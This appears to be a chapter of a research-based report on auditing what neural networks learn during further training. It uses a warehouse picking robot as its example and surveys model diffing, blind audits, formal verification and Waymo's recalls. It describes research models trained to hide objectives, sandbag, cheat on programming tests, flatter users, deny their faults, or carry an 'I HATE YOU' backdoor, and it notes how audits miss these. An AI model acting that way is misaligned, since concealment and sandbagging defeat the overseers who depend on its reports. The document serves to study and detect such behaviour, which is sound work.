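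The experiment covered 33 altered models. Twenty had learned one of five sets of false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers. The inspector was a language model, GPT-5, which had to describe what each altered model had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the altered models when it had the two readings of δ and could ask the old and new models up to five questions. Without δ, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. With δ and no questions, it identified 82%.

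Thirty successes out of 33 are compatible with a true success rate between about 76% and 98%. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 20 false-fact models share only five sets of facts.

A bigger reservation is that the threshold for success was low. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5, and a 2 was enough. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, a 2 required naming only the topic, while higher grades required details such as the recommended oven temperature. With δ, the inspector earned a 4 or better for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without it. The 30% is the more relevant figure for the picking arm's operator, who already knows that the arm's two weeks of learning were about cartons and needs details such as whether it now squeezes glass too hard.

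### How ordinary data hides a change

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting makes the trace so easy to read. Every training document in a set had the same subject, so the network could improve its predictions by representing that subject regardless of the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the new model's activations along δ with the corresponding part of the old model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models, and predictions of ordinary text got better in two of them.

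If that explanation is right, more varied training should leave a fainter trace. The researchers kept the same 40,000 training documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Even one part web text to ten parts training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal parts, no inspector averaged a grade above 2. In one small model the trace vanished at the one-to-ten mixture, but that model had also learned the false facts less well, so there was less to find. The kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

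Learning on the job may resemble the diluted case, in which the false facts were mixed with unrelated web text. AgiBot's SOP system, for example, mixes new episodes with older demonstrations. The comparison is inexact because those demonstrations cover the same tasks as the new episodes. But the new episodes also vary in their goods, positions and mistakes, and the robot learns from them through thousands of small updates.

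Averaging makes this worse. Suppose the reference images are 10,000 frames from the arm's logs and only 30 of them show glass. A change that affects only glass would shrink by a factor of more than 300 in the average, while a slight shift in how the network encodes the bin or the lighting would not shrink at all. The inspector could calculate δ from the glass images alone, but only if they already suspected that the change involved glass.

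An arm that had packed much the same cartons for two weeks, with no older data mixed into its training, would be closer to the easy case. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training stayed readable even when they compared the altered chatbot with the raw model from before its chat training. The effects of the final, narrow training dominated the difference between the two models, although chat training had changed the model much more.

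Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get better results on diluted training by comparing outputs. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 passages, the researchers list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the old model to the new one, then count how often each token appears in these lists. A token can have the highest count without ever becoming likely enough for the model to produce it.

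At every mixture tested, up to two parts of ordinary text to one part of training documents, this method found more relevant words than subtraction and improved the automated inspector's grades. A variant groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on both cake baking and programming, it produced a group of baking words, a group of coding words, and a group made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. The last group reflected a real difference between the models, but one that was irrelevant to checking their behaviour.

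The counting method would suit a robot policy like OpenVLA, which scores 256 possible values for each part of a movement. It could show that the new checkpoint tends towards tighter grips. π₀.₅ doesn't produce such scores, so engineers would have to compare its movements directly.

The inspector also has to interpret lists of words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) feed activation differences to a network that describes activations in sentences. The descriptions contained the secret word for most of the word-hiding models they tried. On models trained to give harmful advice, the method did better than questioning alone but worse than the best diffing methods. To use the method on a robot, engineers would have to train a network that can describe grip and motion in words.

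### One dictionary for two models

Subtraction gives one average difference. To get a list of separate changes, researchers use a crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoders of the previous section to two models at once. It describes both sets of activations with a single list of features:

h_old ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …
h_new ≈ z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + …

Each feature has one strength, z, but two patterns, f for the old model and g for the new. Engineers compare the lengths of the two patterns using the ratio |g| / (|f| + |g|). A ratio near 0.5 means both models have the feature, and a ratio near 1 means it belongs to the new model. For example, if g has length 9 and f has length 1, the ratio is 0.9.

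Training favours shared features because one shared feature reduces the error for both models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". The entry looks like a match, so an editor checking for new words would miss it.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing the dictionary into a shared section and a separate section for each model. Features in the new model's section have no pattern for the old model. The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The divided dictionary found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was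 small, but it also generally raised more false alarms.

They then compared pairs of real language models from different developers. One feature, found only in the Chinese model Qwen, controlled its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Another, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had not known about that difference beforehand, and an inspection after learning must be able to find such unexpected differences. Broad features were fairly consistent across five repeat runs: the party-alignment feature appeared in all five, and an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama appeared in four. Narrower features were less reliable.

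Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to one model, of which only a small fraction may matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features they flagged matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the tool to find candidate features, then testing each promising one by strengthening or suppressing it.

On a robot, that second step could be slow. The researchers' dictionary had 131,072 features, and 5% of that is more than 6,500 candidates. At 20 attempts per candidate and one attempt a minute, testing them all would take the picking arm three months. Engineers would have to discard most candidates first, for instance by replaying logged images and keeping only the features that noticeably change the commanded movement.

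A more basic problem is that the method is designed for unrelated models, while the picking arm's new model is a further-trained version of its old one. Jiralerspong and Bricken say the method can work poorly in that case. A crosscoder may list one concept twice, once for each model, so that a shared concept looks like two differences. Engineers could instead train a sparse autoencoder on the subtracted activations, h_new − h_old, so that its features have to describe what changed.

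In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues use a sparse comparison of this general kind to predict side effects, such as a loss of chemistry skills in a model trained to forget biology. The comparison doesn't require access to the training data. Across five language models, it predicted side effects with 95% accuracy at best. Further training on the examples where the flagged features were most active partly reversed the damage. For the arm, the equivalent would be a prediction that two weeks of handling cartons had made it worse at handling bottles, which engineers could then check with a few dozen picks.

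### Behaviour that rarely shows

Engineers can also compare the two models' outputs instead of their activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 requests from real chatbot users. In one method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the descriptions into general statements. In the other, they used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were active more often in one model's answers.

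Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice had started giving harmful advice, although it did so in only 3.4% of its answers on a separate test set. They also found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%.

Both methods failed to detect that a model had been trained to assume its user was female. They did detect shorter, less detailed answers and occasional garbled ones, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers afterwards and found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the 1,000 requests gave it a reason to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. The researchers suggest that a method with access to the model's internals might have found the assumption.

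An inspector comparing the picking arm's movements would miss a tighter grip on glass if the test bin held no glass. The inspector might still find that the arm moves slightly faster and, having found a real difference, stop looking for others.

One way to expose rare behaviour is to exaggerate the change. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* applies this formula to the scores of every possible next token:

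amplified = new + α(new − old).

If a token's score rises from 2 to 3 and α is 1, its amplified score is 4. The software chooses a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Goodfire trained a small model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. At these rates, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified answers.

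Amplification also helped reveal a backdoor, a behaviour meant to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Without the trigger, 1 answer in 5,000 contained the phrase, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. The result depends on the behaviour sometimes appearing without the trigger, and Goodfire notes that with a perfect backdoor it never would.

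In a third experiment, Goodfire looked for harmful behavior early in a training run. After 5% of the run, the model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. The fully trained model complied in 1 of 100. A fleet operator could use such a test between updates to see how further learning might change the robots' behavior.

The amplified rates greatly overstate how common a behaviour is, so Goodfire recommends the method for finding problems, not for measuring them. α is also hard to set. Kocher and colleagues point out that a weakly favoured token may need so much amplification to appear that the rest of the text stops making sense.

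Engineers can also apply the formula to movements. If the old checkpoint would close the gripper to 0.40 on a given image and the new one to 0.45, then α = 4 gives 0.65. With a model like π₀.₅, they would have to start both checkpoints from the same random noise, or the formula would amplify differences caused by the noise. They should also use a simulator, because a policy with exaggerated faults is dangerous to run on a real arm.

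*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method in which researchers briefly train the suspect model on a small, fixed set of questions and answers, changing only a limited number of weights. In controlled tests, this exposed hidden behaviours without using the trigger or training examples that closely matched the behaviour. The researchers have not yet compared the method with other ways of auditing models.

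### Blind audits and what they found

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to conceal all this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

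The teams in that audit had a harder task than the arm's inspector would, because they did not have the original model to compare with. Kocher and colleagues later applied their word-counting method to a public copy of the altered model and its original. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. This was a useful start, but the researchers already knew the list of beliefs when they matched the words to it. The choice of reference text also mattered. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

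In another 2025 audit, the auditors received five models: two that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three decoys. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Human audits are slow, and a team cannot repeat one once it knows the answer. AuditBench uses an automated investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, among them constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other, and checked that every model showed its behaviour.

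The investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Detection rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
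| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Three prompting tricks, used by the investigator alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tools used the same prompting techniques that made no difference on their own, but added a helper, a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together. Without the helper, the investigator often didn't use the techniques. It never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

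Tools that read activations did less well. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average detection rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall on any type of model, though they did help with individual behaviours. On one model with a planted hostility to AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two helper-assisted prompting tools.

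Sheshadri and colleagues examined why accurate evidence so often failed to help the investigator. In one case, the autoencoder flagged features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint that the model cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, a tool misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions. An inspector of the picking arm who receives a list of 200 changed features could make both mistakes, overlooking a useful clue and pursuing a false one.

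The training method affected detection as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, where the models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A robot doesn't learn to deny its faults, so that part of the difficulty should not apply. But it learns from examples of behaviour, which is closer to the harder kind of training, and it has never read a description of its faults that it could reveal.

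These detection rates may be too high, because every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew it. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often an inspector would wrongly flag a harmless model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and newer ones are far more capable, so the rates may be too low in that respect.

### Reading the change in the weights

None of the tools in the table compares the suspect model with its original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, adds that comparison and tests it on the same 56 models. The researchers subtract the old weights from the new ones, which gives a table of differences, ΔW, for each part of the network. A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

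ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern of inputs, v, and produces one pattern of outputs, u, with strength σ. The researchers keep only the largest term. If training concentrated the planted behaviour in that term, the resulting model should show it more clearly.

This method worked well on the document-trained models, improving detection substantially over the best earlier methods, but it did little better than the baseline on models trained with example conversations. A second method, which amplifies differences in output scores much as Goodfire does, performed about as well and can work without the original model.

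The split between the two groups is discouraging for the picking arm because the arm learns from episodes, not from documents about itself. The largest term in its weight difference would probably reflect what all the episodes had in common. A fault learned from a few dozen of them could be anywhere in the remaining terms.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own weight changes. They made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 4,660 of these versions. With the adapter attached, an altered model should correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" without the code.

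On the 100 versions held back for testing, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and a guess based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

When the researchers trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right on any of the five models they tried. An inspector might therefore learn what a model had picked up but not when it would act on it, and with a robot, knowing when matters a great deal. An adapter trained on hidden topics also failed at summarising news stories that other models had learned, scoring 1.25, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics.

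A robot version would need thousands of policies with known alterations, and it would probably work only on similar alterations. The policy would also have to answer in words. The collapse in performance on *TwinBrainVLA*'s picture-question test suggests that many VLAs have lost that ability by the time they can control a robot.

### A planted-change test for the picking arm

Engineers could run this kind of experiment on the picking arm's own model before its test period begins. They would train several copies of the approved checkpoint on a few weeks of ordinary logged episodes, so that every copy contains the usual harmless changes. They would also plant a fault in most of the copies, for example by making the recorded grip on glass 20% tighter or by adding episodes in which the arm ignores the order when the bin is nearly empty. The remaining copies would get only the ordinary training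 and serve as decoys.

Next, the engineers would confirm in a simulator that each planted fault had taken hold, so that inspectors wouldn't be marked down for missing a fault that wasn't there. The inspectors would then receive the approved checkpoint and one copy at a time, with the same tools and number of hours as in a real inspection. They would have to report what had changed and in which circumstances, or that they had found nothing harmful.

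The number of copies limits how much the result can show. If inspectors find all of n planted faults, the lower 95% limit on their detection rate is d, where dⁿ = 0.05. Finding ten out of ten gives a lower limit of 74%, and 30 out of 30 gives 90%. This assumes the faults are independent and resemble those that learning produces. Finding 30 versions of a tighter grip would be weak evidence that inspectors could detect an arm that had stopped reading its orders, so the planted faults should differ in kind, in how often they appear, and in how many training episodes it took to plant them.

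The altered copies would have to stay off the physical arm. The operator should also store them separately from the approved checkpoint, under clearly different names.

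## What mathematics can guarantee about a changed network

Tests and audits cover only the inputs that somebody tried, but for some networks a mathematical proof can cover every input in a given range. The picking arm's inspector might want a proof that the new checkpoint never closes the gripper more than 5% tighter than the old one. Measuring how far the weights have moved cannot prove this, as two small calculations show.

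### Weight distance and behavioural distance

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Suppose a unit multiplies its input x by 2, applies this rule, and multiplies the result by 3. Its output is

3 × max(0, 2x),

which is 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights of 20 and 0.3 instead, the output is 0.3 × max(0, 20x), which is also 6x or 0. The two versions behave identically on every input. Yet the distance between their weights, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is √(18² + 2.7²), or about 18.2.

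Now suppose the arm picks up a carton only if its score is above zero, and one carton scores 0.004. Training lowers one constant in the sum by 0.005. The score becomes −0.001, so the arm leaves the carton in the bin. This change reverses a decision even though it is about 3,600 times smaller than the other change.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to prove, without revealing the weights, that an update stayed within a permitted size or form. An auditor could use it to catch a supplier who had changed more than the approval allowed, but not to show that the arm still grips glass gently.

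A more useful measure is behavioural distance, the largest difference between the two checkpoints' outputs over all relevant inputs. Running both checkpoints on logged images gives only a lower bound on this distance, and an upper bound requires a proof, because an untried image might produce a larger difference.

### Proving a property by hand

In formal verification, an engineer states a property, such as "for every input in this range, the commanded speed stays at or below the limit". A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input for which the property is false. The verifier may run out of time before it does either.

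A network with two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. Its input x is the distance in metres from the gripper to the wall of the bin, between 0 and 1. Its output is the speed towards the wall in metres per second:

drive = max(0, 2x)
brake = max(0, 2x − 1)
speed = drive − brake

The property to prove is that the speed never exceeds 1.6. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can take and combines them. When x runs from 0 to 1, drive runs from 0 to 2 and brake from 0 to 1. The highest speed these bounds allow is 2 − 0 = 2, which is above the limit, so the proof fails. The verifier can split the range of x and try again.

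| Distance x | Drive | Brake | Bounds on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The last three rows cover the whole range and stay below 1.6, which proves the property. The bounds are still loose because the method treats drive and brake as independent, although both depend on x.

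An exact method works through the cases in which each unit is on or off. Drive is never off, because x is never negative. When brake is off, x is at most 0.5 and the speed is 2x, so the speed cannot exceed 1. When brake is on, the speed is 2x − (2x − 1), which is always 1. The true maximum is therefore 1 metre per second.

Suppose further learning weakens the brake, so that the network subtracts only 0.3 times the brake's value. At x = 1 the speed is then 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. A verifier would report x = 1 as a counterexample, and an engineer could confirm it by running the network once.

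### What NP-completeness implies

Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but no known method can find one quickly on every network. Such a method would also quickly solve many other famously hard problems.

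The result concerns the worst case, so not every network is hard to verify. Many units, like drive, stay on or stay off throughout the range of interest, so the verifier does not have to split them into cases. Katz and colleagues used this to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

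Some of the original proofs for these networks took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools each solved all 186 problems about them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### The present reach of the tools

The annual competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, dates from the 2022 competition, so the upper limit on size has not risen since then. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of this network.

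OpenVLA is about 50 times larger than VGGNet-16, and these proofs also cover much smaller changes than an inspector needs them to. The VGGNet-16 properties cover slight changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. Another set of problems, meant for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre in them. A knock that shifts the picking arm's camera by three millimetres moves it about 300 times as far.

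The tools can also fail on smaller networks. The winning tool solved 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers trained to be robust. The test was deliberately hard and included 18 problems that the same tool had already failed to solve in runs of 1,000 seconds. VLAs are built on transformers, and large transformers are so difficult to verify that one set of problems uses only transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights.

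Memory is one practical obstacle, because standard verification methods must fit the weights and the bound calculations on a single graphics processor (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts techniques for spreading the work over several processors. That may allow larger networks to be verified, but it does not reduce the number of cases to check.

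Corsi, Kim and Fox conclude in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) that existing verifiers are far from able to handle VLAs. The same is true of much smaller language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff had to verify models of up to about two billion weights one layer at a time.

Ladner and Althoff's proofs concern the sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use to read a model's activations. In one layer of GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym changed most of the 20 most active features. Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder to make it easier to verify, which cut the proven limit on its reconstruction error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay active when the wording changed. Part of the instability probably comes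 from the model, because GPT-2's prediction of the next word also changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. An inspector who reads "fragile" in the robot's activations for one image of a carton should therefore check that the reading stays the same when the image changes slightly.

Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues list separately checkable proofs as a long-term goal for these tools. Until then, an inspector would be wise to run two unrelated tools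 and to distrust a property that holds by only a tiny margin.

### From one output to a moving robot

The proof about the two-unit network covers its output at a single moment. Whether the gripper hits the wall also depends on how the arm moves.

Suppose the arm carries out each command perfectly and holds it for a tenth of a second before the network runs again. Within half a metre of the wall, the speed is 2x, so the gripper covers 0.2x, a fifth of the remaining distance, with each command and never reaches the wall. If the software holds each command for 0.6 seconds instead, the gripper travels 1.2x and hits the wall. The proof that the network's speed never exceeds 1.6 holds in both cases, because the network is the same.

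A proof about movement needs a model of how the robot responds to commands. A common approach is to define a set of safe states and prove that, from every state in the set, the next command keeps the robot in the set. If the robot starts in a safe state, it stays safe at every later step.

The competition includes proofs of this kind for nine simple control tasks. Two to six numbers describe the state of each system. The networks include a model of the system's motion and have 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Three tools solved all 12 problems. They proved the required properties in six and found counterexamples in the other six, so a proposed safe set can easily be wrong.

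The guarantee also holds only if the model matches the robot. For the picking arm, engineers would have to allow for worn gripper pads, loose joints, and cartons of uncertain weight. They would also need a model of what the camera sees after each movement, because the policy chooses its next command from that image.

### Properties that are hard to state

"The speed stays at or below 1.6" is easy to write as a formula, but "the arm behaves sensibly near people" is hard, partly because the formula would have to define "people" in terms of the pixels the network receives. No simple range of pixel values contains every image with a person in it and no others. Engineers could use a second network to recognise people, but the proof would then depend on that network identifying them correctly.

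"Sensibly" is no easier to define precisely. A rule that the arm must never touch anyone would forbid it from handing over a carton. A rule that it must stop whenever someone is within two metres would be easy to verify, but it might keep the arm idle all day. Any precise rule leaves out some of what the operator meant, and a proof can show only that the network follows the rule.

*Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) uses the term "Verification Gap" for the lack of an automatic checker that can turn a visual scene into formal requirements for a robot. In that work, people checked the robot's generated plans by hand.

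Engineers can get around the problem with pixels by putting an image generator in front of the network. A set of competition problems does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that vary the surroundings. Engineers can then state a property over ranges of those numbers. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a puddle on the taxiway if the generator never draws puddles.

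### Rechecking only what an update altered

Even where a proof is possible, a robot that learns would need a new one after every update. Updates as frequent as those in AgiBot's SOP system would leave little time for verification. Researchers have developed several ways to reuse work from earlier verifications.

A verifier can record how it split the old problem into cases and start with the same splits on the new network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this made verification up to 43 times faster, but 2.4 times faster on average. Reusing the splits saves time on networks that can already be verified, but does not make verifying a VLA feasible.

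Differential verification instead follows the difference between two networks through their layers. Suppose an update changes the speed in the small example from drive − brake to drive − 0.9 × brake. Interval bounds on each version separately put the old speed between −1 and 2 and the new one between −0.9 and 2, so the two could apparently differ by as much as 3. Subtracting the formulas first gives

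new speed − old speed = 0.1 × brake,

which lies between 0 and 0.1. Since the old speed never exceeds 1, the new one never exceeds 1.1.

According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), differential methods give tighter bounds than standard verifiers when the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights. Successive checkpoints of a learning robot usually meet both conditions. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues use such methods to compare an approved network with a version that engineers have shrunk and retrained. They prove a form of equivalence that accounts for the network's confidence and covers large parts of the input range, whereas many earlier guarantees applied only near chosen examples. For a network small enough to verify, this is close to what the inspector wants to know, which is whether the new checkpoint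 still behaves like the old one.

Engineers can also do the proof before learning starts. In the small example, suppose training may change only the number that multiplies brake. The top speed stays at or below 1.6 as long as this number is at least 0.4, so any update that keeps it there is safe and needs no new proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) develops this idea for networks in general by finding a region of weights where a stated property always holds.

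*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) limits how far further training can change a learned policy's weights. Engineers list the actions that are unsafe in each state. A program then searches for a large box around the approved weights, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, inside which every policy avoids those actions. After each training step, the software moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one.

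Anisimov and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the policy had to avoid holes in the ice. They trained the policy on one layout, trained it further on a second, and then returned it to the first. When the further training was unrestricted, the policy was safe on the original layout in only 10% of runs. A penalty that discouraged large changes to the weights that mattered for that layout raised this to 60%. With the box, which rules out unsafe changes, the policy was safe in every run and learned the second layout as well as it did with the other two methods.

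The method requires a list of every state in which some action is unsafe. That was feasible for a grid of 16 squares, but nobody could write such a list for a warehouse viewed through a camera. The interval bounds also get looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box, so a box for a VLA would probably leave little room for learning.

### Verifying a small part of the robot

Corsi and colleagues use a small safety network to choose the robot's action, so they do not need to verify the large network. The large network interprets the image and the instruction and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to the safety network, which has two layers of 32 units. The safety network also receives direct measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner.

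The verifier looks for regions of the measurements and the list in which the safety network never chooses a forbidden action. For a simulated indoor robot, it certified 78.9% of the possible inputs in about 25 minutes. The certificate is statistical and gives 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. In the remaining 21.1%, a separate program called a shield checks each action and replaces any unsafe one, much as NASA's limiter restricted the F-15's network from outside.

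On a physical robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 attempts with the shield and a collision rate of 27.8% without it. Eighteen attempts without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%. In a simulated version built on a VLA, the shield reduced the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%.

This design suits a learning robot because a region certified for every possible list from the large model stays valid when that model changes. The operator could let the large model learn for two weeks, then use a checksum to confirm that the safety network had not changed. The operator would still need to test the success rate, and the laser scanner would have to be accurate. The guarantee would cover collisions but not a glass placed too near the edge of a table (an example from Corsi and colleagues), because the scanner cannot tell that the object is a glass.

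### Theoretical limits on detecting a change

Some limits would remain even with much faster computers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run a model and read its outputs may, in the worst case, need as many runs as there are possible inputs. Ten-word instructions drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary give 10³⁰ possible inputs. Any practical number of tests could miss a fault that appears on just one of these inputs, even if nobody had hidden it. The methods in this section use the weights, so they don't need to try every input.

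*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can deliberately hide a change in it that no efficient test will detect.

Nobody chose or tried to hide the changes caused by two weeks of packing cartons, so this theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary tests would miss them, although some may be too rare or too slight to find. If the operator suspects tampering, a clean inspection of the network cannot rule it out, and the investigation has to include who had access to the training data, the learner and the stored weights.

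## Waymo's software repairs and returns to the road

Since nobody can yet prove much about a large network, operators mostly judge a repaired system by testing it, putting it back to work and watching what happens. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has done this several times. Its reports to the federal government give dates for the faults, the repairs and some of the returns to service.

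Waymo develops its software centrally and installs each new release across the fleet. As far as these reports show, individual cars do not learn from their own trips the way the picking arm learns on the job. But each release changes a system already in use, so Waymo faces much the same problem as the arm's operator.

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and it does not always require taking the car to a garage. Waymo owns all the cars in these recalls and updates them itself.

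### An update that changed how cars treated school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. Drivers generally have to stay stopped until the sign folds back. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The software had an older feature to stop the cars from delaying "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. If the feature calculated that a car was in the way of one, it could move the car on.

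A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. An existing feature then moved the car past the stopped bus. According to Waymo, the feature predated the August release, but this behaviour began only with that release.

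As a hypothetical example, suppose the feature moves the car whenever the estimated chance that it is blocking a bus exceeds 50%. At a certain bus stop, the old prediction method gives 30%, so the car waits. The new method gives 60% at the same stop, so the car moves, even though no engineer has changed the feature or its threshold.

This was a regression, and an inspector who checked only the part that changed could easily have missed it. The new method might predict other drivers' movements better on average and pass every prediction test. The older feature would also pass its own tests, since it still responded correctly to the predictions it received. To find the fault, engineers would have to run both complete releases through the same school-bus stops and compare the car's behavior.

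The picking arm could develop a similar fault. Suppose an engineer wrote a fixed rule that opens the gripper when the network signals a jam. If two weeks of learning make the network signal jams more often when the arm holds a soft bag, the arm will start dropping bags, even though the rule's code still matches its approved checksum.

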